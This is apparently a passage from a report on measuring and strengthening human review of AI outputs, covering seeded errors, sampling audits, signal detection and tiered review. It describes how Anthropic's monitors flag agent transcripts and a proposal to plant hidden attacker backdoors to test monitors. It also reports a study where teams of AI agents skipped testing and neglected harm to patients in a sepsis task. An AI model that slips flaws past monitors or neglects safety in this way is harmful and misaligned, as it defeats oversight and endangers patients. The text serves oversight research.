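Some signs are more useful alongside a second figure, as a streak of approvals is alongside the fault rate. Suppose 5% of items are faulty and a reviewer catches 60% of the faults, and so objects to 3% of items. The chance that 100 items in a row pass without an objection is about 5%. If only 1% of items are faulty, the chance is about 55%, so the same streak is much weaker evidence that the check has become a formality. The approval trends among code reviewers were hard to interpret for this reason.

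A reviewer's override rate can be compared with the machine's measured error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. This is convincing over a long enough period. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, 500 outputs contain about ten errors, and a reviewer who accepted all 500 missed every one. But a reviewer who overrides ten sound outputs and accepts the ten wrong ones has an override rate that matches the error rate, and has made the results worse.

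Review times can prove only that a check was too short. If Cigna's doctors did spend 1.2 seconds on each denial, they can't have read the patients' files. But a file that stayed open for ten minutes wasn't necessarily read, because the doctor may have been on the phone.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give reasons when they agree with the machine as well as when they disagree, and that organisations audit a sample of the agreements. The audit is probably more useful, since a reviewer can paste the same reason into every form. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. Reviewers whose managers always overrule them may stop objecting, and their records will then look like those of careless reviewers.

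### Planting known errors

Airport screeners so rarely see a real bomb or gun that it is almost impossible to tell from their ordinary records whether they would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener spots the false threat, and the screener gets feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that screeners at many airports who spot too few of these false threats must, under EU rules, retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

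In a study at a European airport, screeners spotted 88% of the false threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, and in others it lay where no terrorist would hide it. The screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, but only 8% of the images of bags.

A screener who recognises a fake doesn't have to search for the weapon, so 88% may overstate how many real weapons screeners would spot. But the unrealistic images can't explain most of the result, because even if screeners had spotted every one of them, they would still have spotted about 82% of the realistic ones.

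Seeding errors also tests only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and running the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. A test that planted only false statements would not have revealed this weakness. It is also unknown how closely the planted errors resemble the mix in real papers.

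The conditions of a test can affect its result as much as the errors planted in it. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts with nine financial figures, at most one of them wrong. It caught a third of the wrong figures when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. Similarly, a person will do better on a test with a quiet hour to complete it than in normal work with two minutes per item. To find out how its check normally performs, an organisation should put the errors into the ordinary queue, unannounced.

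Somebody has to remove the planted errors afterwards. A planted drug error could harm a patient if the doctor signs the note, whereas a false weapon exists only on the screener's monitor. The experiment with planted errors in patient messages avoided this risk by using fictitious patients.

Small tests can also be unfair to individuals. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. A test with 20 errors is enough to identify someone who catches almost nothing, but not to rank two competent reviewers.

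Other fields use similar tests. US clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. The ICO's guidance *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. But most experiments on human oversight use artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), so there is little evidence from real workplaces.

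*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies haven't published such tests of the people who review their AI agents' work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Anthropic's filters should give the most serious transcripts a much better chance of being read, but the company says it hasn't extensively evaluated the AI summaries and human review that follow the flags.

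Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and reporting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people. A test that gave the flaws directly to the human reviewers would not count the flaws that the monitors fail to pass on. Even the proposed test would probably give results that are too favourable, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

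### Re-examining approved items

An organisation can estimate how many real faults get through, which seeded errors don't show, by having someone independent thoroughly examine a random sample of approved items. The examiner works without seeing the first reviewer's reasoning or the AI's recommendation.

If this person re-examines 300 items and finds no serious fault, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of approved items have one. The arithmetic is the same as for the auditor's clean sample. *Missing data as data* gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the share of faulty items at 3/n after n clean items.

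At one million items a year, a rate just under 1% could still mean up to 10,000 serious faults. Lowering that limit to 1,000 would require re-checking about 3,000 items without finding a serious fault. At 20 minutes each, the work would grow from 100 hours to 1,000. If the person found one serious fault among the 300 items, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or 16,000 faults a year.

These limits assume that the second examination misses nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the second examiner finds only 60% of serious faults, the limit after 300 clean re-checks is about 1.7%. If both examiners rely on the same AI tool, they may overlook the same faults, and the re-checks will look clean even though those faults remain.

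A low fault rate also doesn't prove that the first check works. Suppose 0.5% of approved items have a serious fault. If 2% had one before review, the reviewers removed about three-quarters of the faults, but if the rate was already 0.5%, they removed almost none and the check is a formality. The organisation can tell these cases apart by also examining a random sample of items before anyone reviews them.

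### Ability and willingness to object

Reviewers can miss faults because they don't recognise them, or because they notice something odd and let it pass. Signal detection theory, a psychological framework for judgements based on uncertain evidence, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying it to people who oversee AI. The paper distinguishes sensitivity, or how well someone tells errors from correct outputs, from response bias, or how readily they report an error from the same evidence.

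Suppose three reviewers each see 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items approved | 900 | 900 | 959 |
| Faulty items rejected (hits) | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Sound items rejected (false alarms) | 20 of 900 | 80 of 900 | 1 of 900 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.85 | 0.51 | 2.81 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.58 | 1.09 | 1.66 |

A and B have the same approval rate, but A catches four times as many faults. B does only slightly better than someone who rejects 100 items at random, who would catch about ten. The last two rows come from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

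d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer can't tell faulty items from sound ones. A higher c means the reviewer wants stronger evidence before objecting.

C can tell faulty items from sound ones about as well as A but objects only when almost certain, so more training in spotting faults probably wouldn't help C much. The cause may be a productivity target that rewards fast acceptance. Gaube and colleagues list such targets among the pressures that undermine oversight. B's low d′ could come from a lack of skill or from not reading the items. If B scores much higher on similar items in an unhurried test, B has the skill but isn't using it in normal work.

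Counting only hits would give a perfect score to a reviewer who rejects everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends mixing true but surprising statements with the planted errors and counting how many of the true statements people wrongly change. It also applies a standard correction, adding half a case to each count, because the z-scores used to calculate d′ are infinite at rates of 0% and 100%. With ten errors and ten sound items, a reviewer who approves everything then has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%. Because the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, as it is for a reviewer who rejects everything.

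An AI recommendation can change how much evidence people need before they accept something, without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with AI recommendations and some without. Accuracy didn't differ clearly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme. An organisation that compared only accuracy would have missed this difference. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but they needed no more evidence to accept a theme than people who knew less. The participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, so the effect may be larger or smaller among professionals.

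All these calculations require agreement on which items are faulty. It is usually easy to agree that a drug dose is wrong, but Langer and colleagues point out that an organisation must choose a standard of fairness before it can judge whether a hiring recommendation is unfair.

### When the measure becomes a target

Once managers reward a measure, people can improve the number without improving the check, a problem often called Goodhart's law. A minimum review time encourages reviewers to leave items open while they do something else. A quota for comments will produce remarks about spelling, and a quota for overrides may lead people to reject sound work.

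Checklists are even easier to satisfy. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine one for the EU's AI Act with a box for whether the overseer has heard about automation bias and another for whether they have a stop button. A company could tick both boxes even if its overseers catch no errors. Testing whether overseers catch errors is more convincing, but it takes expertise in running experiments, and a company may have to repeat the test when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest, as one compromise, testing only where the checklist leaves doubt. This would save money, but a company with a perfect checklist would not be tested, even if its overseers didn't read what they were supposed to check.

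Direct tests can lose their value too. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has people try to carry prohibited items through airport checkpoints. Local staff ran these tests until the agency hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports in 2015. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, according to GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), so the earlier pass rates were probably too high.

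The gap could have arisen without cheating, since officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. It narrowed after the TSA told local directors about the contractor's results and kept the contractor on. But outside testers aren't always stricter. TSA staff marked the screeners' annual certification tests more strictly than the contractor they replaced, and pass rates fell.

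The false-threat data also had gaps. In 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the TSA, partly because some new X-ray machines couldn't run the software. A national average would not have reflected how well screeners at those airports were doing.

The TSA also adjusts its collection of false threats. It may replace an image that almost every screener spots, and it reconsiders images that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically hard. This keeps the test useful, but it makes hit rates from different years hard to compare unless some images stay the same. If an organisation dropped every seeded error its reviewers found difficult, its hit rate would rise even though the reviewers missed as many real faults as before.

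## Which arrangements keep a check effective?

Researchers know much more about how checks weaken than about how to keep them strong. Good trials support some remedies, but others are still only proposals.

| Arrangement | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| More review for the riskiest items | Randomised trials in breast screening and at Meta | Strong in screening, moderate for code |
| Person and machine judge separately | Recalculation from ten sets of past decisions | Moderate |
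| A limit on items per reviewer | Long use in US laboratories and a study of reading speed | Moderate |
| One named person responsible | A randomised test at Meta and experiments with AI agents | Moderate for speed, weak for finding faults |
| A real power to stop work | Experiments with AI agents and case histories | Weak |
| Output tied to review capacity | No trial | Proposal |
| Rotation and regular unaided work | No trial | Proposal |

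### Extra review for the riskiest changes

Meta's RADAR system picks out safe code changes that need no human reviewer. Meta has also tested giving the riskiest changes more review. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe a five-week randomised test in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. It covered 15,794 changes, the 5% that a model rated most likely to cause a production incident. Meta also uses the model's risk scores to let safer changes through when it would otherwise freeze its code.

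For about half of the changes, software assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code or its author. It also warned authors who tried to merge without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer. Authors could clear the warning with a plan for safely reversing the change, or bypass it by giving a brief reason.

| Outcome | Difference from ordinary review |
|---|---|
| Changes that authors abandoned | +13.1% |
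| Changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
| Reviewers' active reading time | +1.0% |
| Time from opening to merging | +0.5% |
| Rejections by reviewers | No clear difference |

These are relative differences. If 20 in 100 risky changes would have fallen below the threshold without the extra review, about 22 would have done so with it. The extra review caused very little delay, and authors seem to have reconsidered some risky work.

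Paraspatki and colleagues describe their outcomes as proxies, and they did not count incidents. The model itself produces the risk scores, so the scores may have fallen partly because authors learned what lowers them. An abandoned change may have been a bad idea, or a good one that was no longer worth the trouble. The test also can't separate the effect of the additional reviewer from that of the warning.

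In a second test, on 5,372 changes, Meta compared two ways of choosing the additional reviewer. The new method favoured people who had recently worked on the same files or with the same author. The reviewers it recommended wrote 9.9% more comments and approved 7.8% more changes. But authors weren't clearly more likely to abandon a change or reduce its risk, so a more active reviewer doesn't necessarily change the result.

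### What a low-risk tier needs

In the Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist still read every low-scoring image. An organisation that wants to skip this step needs to have people read a random sample of the low-scoring images instead.

Specialists can find abnormalities that an AI tool missed by reading the slides it cleared. In the cervical screening study *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides*, an AI tool classified nearly 70% of slides as free of abnormal cells. Specialists read all 29,625 of these slides and found abnormalities in 1.7%, or about 510, all of the milder kinds.

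US federal rules, published online in the eCFR, already require a second person to review at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that a screener found negative, before the laboratory reports the results. The selection must be random but include patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, whose cases are more likely to contain something the screener missed.

The organisation also needs a rule for moving the threshold between tiers, preferably set before anyone is under pressure to loosen it. It could send more items to people as soon as the sample contains too many faults, but send fewer only after several clean months. The count of clean months should restart with each new version of the tool. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) has a similar rule for people. Laboratories must assess screeners every three months, instead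 of the usual six, during a screener's first year with a semi-automated device.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may not form an opinion of their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to prevent this. They had 199 online workers look at pictures of meals and pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

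When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately, and 48% of the time under the three designs. The designs raised the share of correct answers on these questions from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI got 49% right. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, the designs made no clear difference to accuracy. Participants also found the designs more complex, so staff might try to get round them.

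Expertise somewhat reduces reviewers' errors when the AI is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested decisions about tutoring. Trained tutors who saw a wrong label from an AI were wrong 66% of the time, and online participants were wrong 75.5% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestion made fewer mistakes on the same questions.

Asking reviewers to write down their reasons might also make them think, but there is little evidence for this. Meta required authors who bypassed its warning to give a reason, but did not test that requirement separately.

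### When a person improves on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experimental studies and found that people and AI together scored, on average, 0.23 standard deviations below whichever was better alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

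The same researchers have since built a version of their analysis that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons come from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

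Adding a reviewer to a machine that is already better at the task can make the average result worse if the reviewer overrules the machine when it is right. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to give people the items or questions they judge best instead of having them recheck everything. Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a check's value, since a reviewer who slightly lowers it may still prevent a rare disaster.

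Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose an arrangement in which nobody has to judge the machine's advice. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. If each person is right with probability h, the machine with probability m, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

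accuracy = h × m + h × (1 − m) × h + (1 − h) × m × h

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the machine is right. With h and m both at 80%, accuracy is 89.6%, and 32% of cases need a second person. In another 4%, the first person and the machine agree on the wrong answer, so no second person reviews the case.

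Berger and colleagues applied the method to more than 41,000 past decisions in ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news. It beat the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, in all ten datasets. The overall margin was 4.45 percentage points. When the AI was right and a person disagreed, that person adopted its advice only 34% of the time, but a second person who judged the case afresh agreed with the AI 71% of the time.

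When the AI was wrong, the method's accuracy was 11.9 points lower than with advice, compared with 10.4 points higher when the AI was right. With those differences, the method is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and in these datasets it was right 77% of the time. But an organisation that mainly wants to catch the AI's rare mistakes might prefer the usual arrangement.

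The method also takes more work, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. Berger and colleagues combined decisions that people had already made, so nobody in the study actually worked this way. The method suits questions with a few possible answers, such as whether to recall a patient. To use it for a clinical note, the doctor would have to write a note too, which would defeat the purpose of the draft. A doctor could instead list the main facts before opening the draft, but this is untested.

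A trial with 70 US doctors casts some doubt on the rule that people should always decide before seeing the AI's opinion. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 85% for doctors who saw the AI's opinion first, 82% for those who gave their own answer first, and 75% for those without AI. The difference between the first two groups could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better than those who answered first.

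The trial doesn't show which order is better for catching mistakes, because the AI did at least as well alone as the doctors did with its help, and the researchers planted no errors. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI seems to have drawn on them despite instructions not to. To keep the two judgements independent, the organisation has to record the AI's answer before the AI receives the person's.

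### Limits on how much one person reviews

US law has long limited how many Pap tests, which are cell samples from the cervix, one person can examine. The limit followed a 1987 newspaper report on "Pap mills" whose staff had an incentive to rush, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). A person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spend at least eight hours on that many, an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who reads slides for four hours may examine 50. Supervisors also set a limit for each person, based partly on that person's accuracy.

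Screeners seem to miss more when they read faster. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites research by Elsheikh and colleagues in which, as the time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, the share of slides in which screeners found something abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3% and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. These results support having a limit, but not the exact number. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist, told Paxton that the original limits had no scientific backing, though she credited them with helping to improve quality.

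The daily limit on slides became harder to apply when software began to select the parts of a slide for people to look at. Regulators first allowed 200 slides a day with one such device and 170 with another. They later clarified that a slide counts as half if the person looks only at the selected areas, and as one and a half if the person then examines the whole slide. A screener can therefore review 200 slides a day by looking only at the selected areas, but only 66 if every slide needs a full examination. This rule seems a good model for other work because it lets people review more items only when each takes less reading.

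A limit on the number of slides a person may screen in a day can turn into a quota. Federal rules say the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target", but Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories, estimated that at least 95% of screeners had the maximum as their personal limit. He had never seen a laboratory catch its own breach. The penalty for a breach is that the laboratory must re-examine every slide the person screened that day. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health proposed raising its own stricter limit for gynaecological slides from 80 a day to 100.

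Moving work to less busy reviewers helps only if they have the expertise to do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a test at Meta with 28,000 code authors, in which the software that suggests reviewers began to favour those who had spent less time reviewing that week. Code authors picked the top suggestion for about 20% of changes, down from 30%, because they skipped people who lacked the expertise. Changes didn't get through review any faster.

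### Limits on output and the power to stop it

If producers keep working at full speed, a limit on reviewers only lengthens the queue. An organisation could stop producers from starting new items while too many await review. Reviewers who have 30 hours a week and need 20 minutes per item can review 90 items a week, so the 91st would have to wait. Some open-source projects limit how many pull requests each contributor can have open, but there is no good evidence on how well this works. Producers could also avoid the limit by combining several items into one, unless larger items count for more, as slides that need a full reading do.

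Somebody must also be able to hold back a faulty item. Meta's warning only partly does this, since any author can bypass it. Few did, according to Paraspatki and colleagues, so a weak stop may be enough where most people cooperate. But authors in a hurry may be the most likely both to bypass the warning and to have made a mistake. Meta records every bypass, so it could check whether those changes cause more incidents. A stop that nobody can bypass would be safer for irreversible actions, but every false alarm would then delay work.

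### Making one person responsible

When many people share a job, each may assume that somebody else is checking the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem among AI agents. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

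With three of the five AI models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams of agents than for those built by a single agent. With the other two models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm or try to fix it, and these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller, and the same differences in behaviour explained them less well.

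Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Agents that reviewed one another's work did not consistently close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either. Two other measures did better on the sepsis task:

| Change to the team | Additional sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
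| One agent leads on safety and may change any file | 26 |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | 15 |
| Both | 32 |

The safety lead helped mainly by getting the team to test the program and fix the problems it found. The specification had little effect on testing, but it seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. A more cautious program treats more patients, which costs more. All the agents were Claude models, and other models may behave differently.

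People may benefit from a named lead too, but the evidence is limited to speed. Authors at Meta can ask a whole team to review a change. In a test with 12,500 authors, Rigby and colleagues had software also pick one person to review each such change. Changes spent 11.6% less time in review, and reviewers spent about as long reading each one. The researchers did not measure whether reviewers found more faults.

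Meta's reviewers were waiting for one another, whereas the AI agents did their own parts and neglected the work as a whole. A human safety lead also faces pressures the agents did not, such as a full calendar or a manager who wants to launch. A lead without real authority, which NASA's safety office also lacked, will mostly be someone to blame, and colleagues may check less because they trust the lead to check.

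### Keeping reviewers able to judge

The colonoscopy studies left it unclear whether doctors lose skill after working with AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues' averages don't cover long-term effects such as skill retention. Regular unaided work is therefore an unproven precaution. Berger and colleagues' method would make it part of the normal job, because people always judge the case without seeing the AI's answer.

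Practicing unaided review need not take much time. If a review takes ten minutes without the AI tool and six with it, and reviewers do one item in ten without it, the average rises from six minutes to 6.4. Managers may still be tempted to cancel the practice when the queue grows.

Rotation moves people between producing and reviewing, or between kinds of item. It could reduce monotony and leave more people able to take over when someone is away. But it leaves reviewers somewhat less familiar with the work, and Meta's second test suggests that reviewers who know the code engage more with it. An office could rotate one or two reviewers at a time, so that experienced colleagues remain.

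### A design for an office whose volume triples

In the earlier example, the office had five reviewers who each worked two hours a day, which gave them six minutes for each of 100 items. Suppose AI tools raise the volume to 300 items, and managers increase reviewing time to three hours per person, or 900 minutes in all. This untested design schedules only 720 of those minutes, because queues grow quickly when reviewers are always busy.

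| Work | Items a day | Who checks | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk tier | 30 | One person judges before seeing the software's verdict, and a second settles about ten disagreements | 240 |
| Middle tier | 60 | One named person, who can see the software's comments | 360 |
| Low-risk tier | 210 | Software checks everything, and people read a random 15 before release | 90 |
| Re-check of items that people approved | 5 | A different person, who doesn't see the first verdict | 30 |
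| Reserve for busy days | – | – | 180 |

This comes to about 24 reviews per person per day. The limit is 30, which the office doesn't treat as a target. The high-risk tier also gives each reviewer about six items a day to judge unaided.

The tiers are worthwhile only if the risk score places enough of the faults in the upper two. Suppose reviewers find half of the faults when they spend six minutes on each item, but only 30% when they spread the same 720 minutes over all 300 items. The tiers then catch more faults only if the upper two contain more than 60% of them. The office can test this beforehand by scoring old items whose faults it already knows.

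In a month of 20 working days, people read 300 of the 4,200 low-risk items. After any serious fault, they re-read that month's other items of the same kind. This follows the US rule for Pap tests, which requires a laboratory to re-examine a patient's normal slides from the past five years after a serious finding. If people find three serious faults in the month's sample, the office restores full review of low-risk items.

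| True share of low-risk items with a serious fault | Chance of restoring full review that month |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 94% |

These figures assume that the readers find every fault in the sample. If they find only 60%, the chance in the middle row falls to about 27%, so the office should also plant a few errors to learn how many its readers miss. The office sends more kinds of item to the low-risk tier only after three months without a serious fault in the sample, and it restarts the three-month count whenever the software changes.

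One named person, who doesn't answer to the managers responsible for output, can restore full review before the trigger is reached but can't cancel the trigger. The planned hours allow full review of about 110 items a day, so the office has to decide in advance which 190 will wait.
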